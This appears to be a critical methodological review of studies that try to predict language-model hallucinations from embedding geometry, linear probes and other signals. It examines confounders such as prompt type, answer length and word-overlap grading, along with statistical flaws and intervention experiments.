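The team used templates to write 449 prompts: 98 factual questions, 120 questions about things that don't exist (such as the CEO of an invented company), 30 impossible requests (such as the exact decimal expansion of π), 120 vague or subjective prompts, and 81 borderline questions about obscure or recent facts. Ten models answered them, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Those three models also graded every answer by majority vote. An answer was a hallucination if it presented made-up facts as true. Declining was often the right response to a question about something nonexistent.

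The geometry came from a separate encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns each prompt into 1,536 numbers.

| Score | Calculation | A high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | Distance from the average of all the prompts | Far from the centre |
| Curvature | Variance among the 30 nearest neighbours that a flat fit leaves unexplained | Poorly fitted by a flat surface |
| Density | Average cosine distance to the 10 nearest neighbours | Sparse surroundings |
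| Local dimension | TwoNN, from the distances to the two nearest neighbours | Many directions of variation |

The names "centrality" and "density" are misleading, since high values mean the opposite of what one would expect.

The encoder can score a prompt before any model has answered, but the prompt's four scores are the same for all ten models. The scores therefore cannot account for differences between models, such as GPT-4o-mini hallucinating on 17.8 per cent of prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 on only 1.3 per cent. At best, they can identify prompts that are difficult for models in general. Such prompts exist, since the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.32.

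The neighbours in this test are other prompts in the benchmark. Adding a thousand cooking questions would move the centre and give some prompts new neighbours, but it wouldn't change any model's answers. The original density account concerns sparse training data, which these scores don't measure.

### What the scores predicted

Cassim and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which weights and sums the four scores, then converts the total into a probability of hallucination. The regression covered 3,680 answers, which matches ten for each of the 368 prompts that weren't borderline.

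| Score | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | −3.62 | 1.10 | 0.001 |
| Curvature | −1.21 | 0.32 | below 0.001 |
| Density | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Local dimension | 0.00 | 0.002 | 0.98 |

Density and local dimension had no significant effect overall. Curvature did, but in the unexpected direction, with more hallucination in flatter regions. The team suggests, but didn't test, that models become cautious where neighbouring prompts are of different kinds and extrapolate too confidently across the flat gaps between groups of prompts.

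The paper repeats the analysis with two other encoders. The simple correlation between curvature and hallucination was −0.005 with the original encoder, 0.006 with an open one, and −0.035 with a larger OpenAI encoder. Only the last is statistically significant, and the paper acknowledges that the signal is very weak and depends on the encoder. Centrality correlated more consistently with hallucination, at −0.116, −0.111 and −0.046, but even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only 1.3 per cent of the variation.

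A score can have a significant coefficient but no simple correlation with failure if another score masks its effect. For example, if prompts with high curvature tended to lie near the centre, the lower risk associated with curvature and the higher risk associated with centrality could cancel out. The coefficient measures the association between curvature and risk among prompts with the same centrality, density and local dimension, but a user who ranked prompts by curvature alone would predict failure no better than chance.

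Prompt category was a much better predictor. Category alone had an AUROC of 0.955, and adding geometry raised it to 0.971. The gain is about as large as the published uncertainty of the combined AUROC (±0.015), although a likelihood-ratio test gave a p-value of 0.012.

These two figures seem to count prompts, not single answers. The judges found 309 hallucinations among 4,490 answers, but the paper reports a hallucination rate of 85.8 per cent for questions about nonexistent things. That would be about 1,030 of 1,200 answers, so the rate must count prompts, presumably the 103 of 120 on which at least one model hallucinated. For impossible requests, the rate of 33.3 per cent would be 10 of 30 prompts. If no factual or vague prompt had failed, ranking prompts by these two rates would give an AUROC of 0.96. Most of the failures in this benchmark can therefore be predicted from whether the question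 is about something invented.

The near match with 0.955 also suggests that very few factual prompts failed. Among factual questions, the average local dimension was 122.6 for hallucinated answers and 18.3 for correct ones. This is one of the paper's most striking results, but if few prompts failed, it depends on a handful of them. TwoNN is also very noisy for single points. If each value came from a single pair of distances, the second neighbour would be 5.6 per cent further away than the first for a dimension of 18.3, and 0.8 per cent further for 122.6. Prompts from one template that differ in a single name could easily have neighbours at such similar distances.

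### Checking the conclusions

In Cassim and colleagues' results, prompts further from the centre of the embedding space had fewer hallucinations. The coefficient for centrality is negative, as are the simple correlations with all three encoders. The paper nevertheless concludes that models hallucinate on outliers, meaning prompts far from the centre. As support, it gives an average distance of 0.67 for the prompts that most models failed on, but no average for the others.

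The negative sign could come from the benchmark's mix of questions. Suppose 75 questions about invented companies sit at one point and 25 factual questions sit at another, 1 unit away. The centre, the average of all 100 points, is then 0.25 from the invented companies and 0.75 from the factual questions, so hallucinations are associated with a shorter distance from the centre. If the counts were swapped, the distances would swap too and the sign would reverse, even though the models behaved the same.

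The paper reports that centrality reduces the odds of hallucination by 97.3 per cent, but this is for an increase of one unit, which is more than the hardest prompts' distance from the centre. An increase of 0.1 would lower the odds by about 30 per cent.

A more serious problem is that the regression treats the ten answers to each prompt as independent, although they share the same four scores and their errors are correlated. As a rough correction, one can multiply the variance of each coefficient by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.32, the factor is 3.9, so the standard errors roughly double. The ratio of coefficient to standard error falls from 3.8 to 1.9 for curvature and from 3.3 to 1.7 for centrality, both below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. A proper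 analysis would group the answers by prompt, and preferably by template too, because prompts from the same template resemble each other.

The curvature score may reflect how many directions a neighbourhood varies in, rather than how much it bends. Suppose a perfectly flat neighbourhood varies equally in all of its directions, and a flat fit keeps five of them. With many points, the unexplained share is 0 if the neighbourhood has five directions, 50 per cent if it has ten, and 75 per cent if it has twenty. This effect would be hard to separate from curvature with only 30 neighbours in 1,536 dimensions. "Flatter" may therefore just mean that a prompt's neighbours differ from one another in fewer ways, as questions from a single template do. The paper doesn't specify how many directions its fit keeps. Its formula uses the same letter for that number and for the number of neighbours, but 30 points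 vary in at most 29 directions, so keeping 30 would leave nothing unexplained.

The grading needs a similar check. The paper reports that a human annotator agreed with the judges on 90 per cent of 50 random answers, but gives the count as 40, which is 80 per cent. At the overall hallucination rate of 7 per cent, 50 random answers would include only three or four hallucinations, too few to show much about how well the judges recognise them. The three judges were also among the ten models tested, so they graded their own answers.

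The team also proposes an early-warning system that flags the riskiest 30 per cent of prompts and catches 88.7 per cent of hallucinations. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 1,104 answers, 62 of them hallucinations. Because 1,104 isn't a multiple of ten, the split can't have kept all ten answers to each prompt together, so the system was probably trained on other answers to some of the test prompts. A regression with four weights can't memorise hundreds of prompts, so the resulting error may be small, but it could be large for the random forests that the team also used. A simpler baseline would flag every question about something nonexistent. These questions make up 33 per cent of the 368 prompts and include most of those that fail, and flagging them requires no geometry.

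### What each control catches

The same problems can affect any test of whether geometry predicts errors.

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Type of prompt | The score recognises a kind of question that models usually get wrong |
| Word frequency | The score picks out rare names, which models know less about |
| Answer length | The score rises with the number of tokens, and wrong answers tend to be longer |
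| Vector norm | The score mostly reflects the length of the vectors |
| Model confidence | The score repeats what the model's output probabilities already show |
| Linear probe | A much simpler calculation on the same vectors predicts errors better |
| Several estimators and neighbourhood sizes | The result depends on one arbitrary setting, or mistakes thin sampling for bending |
| Held-out prompts and datasets | The score, or the choice of layer, fits only the data used to develop it |
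| Intervention | The geometry and the errors have a common cause |

Some of these controls already affect how to interpret the results above. Feature norm predicted accuracy under shift better than curvature did, and softmax confidence usually predicted wrong labels better than density did.

A geometric score should improve on all the baselines combined, because beating each one separately isn't enough. To test this, researchers can fit a model that predicts failure from all the baselines, then add the geometric score and measure the improvement on prompts that neither version has seen. Another option is to compare only cases that match on the confounder, such as right and wrong answers of the same length.

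The held-out data must also be independent of the data used to fit the predictor. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits its data by question, because states from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) computes the scaling and principal components from the training data alone, which keeps information about the test cases from leaking into the predictor.

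### Shortcuts in the question and the benchmark

The type of prompt matters in standard benchmarks as well as in homemade ones. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) separates information in a model's hidden state about the question, such as its subject and format, from information about the model itself, such as whether it has learned the relevant fact. Information about the question is the same for every model, and a hallucination predictor can do well using it alone. For example, a model guessing on two-option questions is right half the time, while a guess at an open question is almost always wrong, so a predictor that detects the format does better than chance. Subject can matter too. On one dataset of factual questions, the share that Llama 3 8B answered correctly tended towards 0 for some subjects and towards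 1 for others.

Seo and colleagues propose estimating how well errors can be predicted from the question alone, and attributing only the remaining predictive performance to the model's self-knowledge. By this standard, none of a separate encoder's performance counts as self-knowledge, since its vectors contain nothing about the model that answers. Its scores may still be useful for sending difficult questions to a person, but they can't show that errors come from the geometry of the answering model's representations.

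The way a benchmark supplies its answers can create another shortcut. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 hallucination detection methods on six datasets, four of which supply the answers instead of having the model write them. On HaluEval, one of those four, a control that only compared the wording of hallucinated and reference answers, without access to any model, reached an AUROC of 0.98. The paper's own detector, which uses changes in the hidden states between layers, scored 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers to the same questions, the detector's AUROC dropped to 0.62.

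### Answer length and grading by word overlap

Length is a particularly awkward confounder for scores that count directions, such as the D-Score. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared several detectors with simple measures of length, using answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of short factual questions. One detector, effective rank, estimates how many directions the representations occupy, and its correlation with answer length was 0.76 for Llama and 0.80 for Mistral. Another, Eigenscore, measures how widely the hidden states of several sampled answers spread, and its correlations were 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. The table gives the average AUROC for prompts with five example questions.

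| Predictor | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |

For both models, the number of words or tokens in one answer detected hallucinations almost as well as effective rank did, and the average length of several answers detected them better. Hallucinated answers were longer on average, possibly because one mistake led to further invented detail. Length is therefore a warning sign on these questions, but a score that mainly tracks length provides no evidence about manifolds.

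Grading can exaggerate the effect of length. Many studies, including the one by Yin and colleagues, grade answers by word overlap with a reference answer, commonly measured with ROUGE. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual pass mark, even when they were right, so a method that detects long answers appears to detect false ones. With Mistral and no example questions, effective rank had an AUROC of 0.925 on a set of real search queries when ROUGE graded the answers, but only 0.678 when a language model graded them. Human graders agreed much more often with the language model than with ROUGE, although the sample deliberately included many answers that the two methods graded differently.

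The paper's headline drop of up to 45.9 per cent is for perplexity, whose score fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calculates this percentage relative to the lower score. The drop is 31 per cent of the original score, which is still large.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a logistic regression on a model's hidden states. It learns one weight for each coordinate from answers labelled right or wrong, and needs no estimate of density, curvature or dimension. If a probe predicts errors much better than a geometric score computed from the same hidden states, those states contain information about correctness that the score misses.

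Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and reports AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 on four datasets. Some of these results need the same scrutiny as the geometric scores. One dataset was HaluEval, where wording alone is almost enough to identify hallucinated answers. Another, where the probes scored between 0.998 and 1.000, had 400 true and false statements generated from only 78 facts. Unless the train-test split kept all statements about the same fact together, most facts in the test set also appeared in training. Aiersilan also chose the best layer by its score on the test data.

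Results for the same model and dataset can differ widely between studies. The table compares probes of Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false beliefs.

| Study | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | 0.656 |
| Aiersilan | 0.914 |
| Cho and colleagues, *The Confidence Manifold* | 0.92 |

The studies chose layers and split the data differently, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. A comparison between a probe and a geometric score is therefore fair only if both use the same answers and the same data split.

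*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares linear probes with local intrinsic dimension on TruthfulQA, using 11 models with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters. All answers to a question were kept on the same side of the split. The linear probes had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97, while local intrinsic dimension, estimated by the method of Yin and colleagues, scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Neither answer length nor vector norm explains the probes' success, since answer length had an AUROC of 0.54 and the correlations with vector norm were below 0.15.

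They also found that a much simpler rule was about as good as a trained probe. The rule reduces the representations to between two and eight dimensions, chosen using the labels, then computes the average position of right and wrong answers and assigns a new answer to the closer average. Methods that also model the shape or spread of the two groups did no better. This suggests that an answer's position carries most of the information and that the curvature around it adds little. The comparison with local dimension isn't entirely even, because only the rule needs labels. But on GPT-2, the rule reached an AUROC of 0.69 with only 25 labelled answers and 0.76 with 100.

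These probes have clear limits. Cho and colleagues, like Aiersilan, used answers supplied by the benchmark. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the models trained to follow instructions. Probes also had no consistent advantage over the model's own confidence. On three standard question sets, the probability one model gave to "true" when asked whether an answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95, while the rule based on average positions scored 0.91 to 0.97. The internal signal was much better only on TruthfulQA, where models are often confidently wrong.

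When models write their own answers, probes still work on some datasets. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, SAPLMA averaged 0.879 over twelve models on one set of freely written answers. On another set, where the model had to stay faithful to source passages, SAPLMA scored 0.46 for the largest Llama model. They write that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there, but their table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39.

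### Predicting errors before the model answers

Prompt geometry is meant to predict failure before the model answers, so the closest baselines are probes that use only the prompt. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) provides a good template for a controlled test. For each of 444 programming tasks, Di Cicco took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's hidden state at the last token of the task, before the model had written any code. He trained a probe on these states to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. Each task had only one attempt, so no task could appear in both the training and test data. He chose the layer using only the training data and repeated the procedure on 50 random splits.

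The probe's average AUROC was 0.881. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, so some of the probe's success might have come from recognising long prompts. To check this, Di Cicco fitted a straight line from prompt length to each of the 2,560 coordinates and subtracted the predicted value. The probe still scored 0.842 on what was left, so length explains only a small part of its success.

Task difficulty is another possible confounder besides prompt length. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, so a probe that detected difficulty would also do well. Seo and colleagues would call this information about the question, not about this model. One could check for it by repeating the subtraction with the difficulty rating, or by testing the probe within each difficulty level.

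Testing on other kinds of question also makes it less likely that a probe relies on a shortcut. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on general trivia questions. The probes also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They were better predictors than the models' stated confidence.

An even stricter control is to compare two answers to the same question, which keeps subject, format and difficulty the same. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted correctness from the hidden states after the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning. Across different questions, surface features of the text predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. Between two answers to the same question, the hidden states still contained some signal about correctness.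 A score computed from the prompt alone can't distinguish the two answers, because it is the same for both.

### Intervening on the representation

A signal that still predicts errors after every other control may be only a by-product of whatever causes them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* similarly notes that a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe finds.

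Cho and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects a Qwen model's answers by adding a multiple of it to the model's hidden states while it answered. Pushing the states one way raised the error rate from 56 to 61 per cent, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 52. The difference between the two was 9.1 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for random directions of the same length. The direction therefore affects the answers, although most of the errors remained.

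Cassim and colleagues could not run an equivalent experiment on their embeddings because the answering models never receive them, so the team could change only the prompts. They altered ten factual prompts in five ways, for example by adding confusing context, but none of the 50 altered prompts caused a hallucination, so the results can't link errors to geometry. They acknowledge that their scores may be symptoms of a model's uncertainty and not its cause.

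A more informative experiment would rewrite questions about invented things to change their curvature scores but not their meaning, and check whether the hallucination rate changed too. With an open model, researchers could edit the hidden states directly to change their curvature while keeping their norm, local density and position along the probe's direction fixed. A suitable control, based on the random directions used by Cho and colleagues, would be an edit of the same size that doesn't change the curvature.
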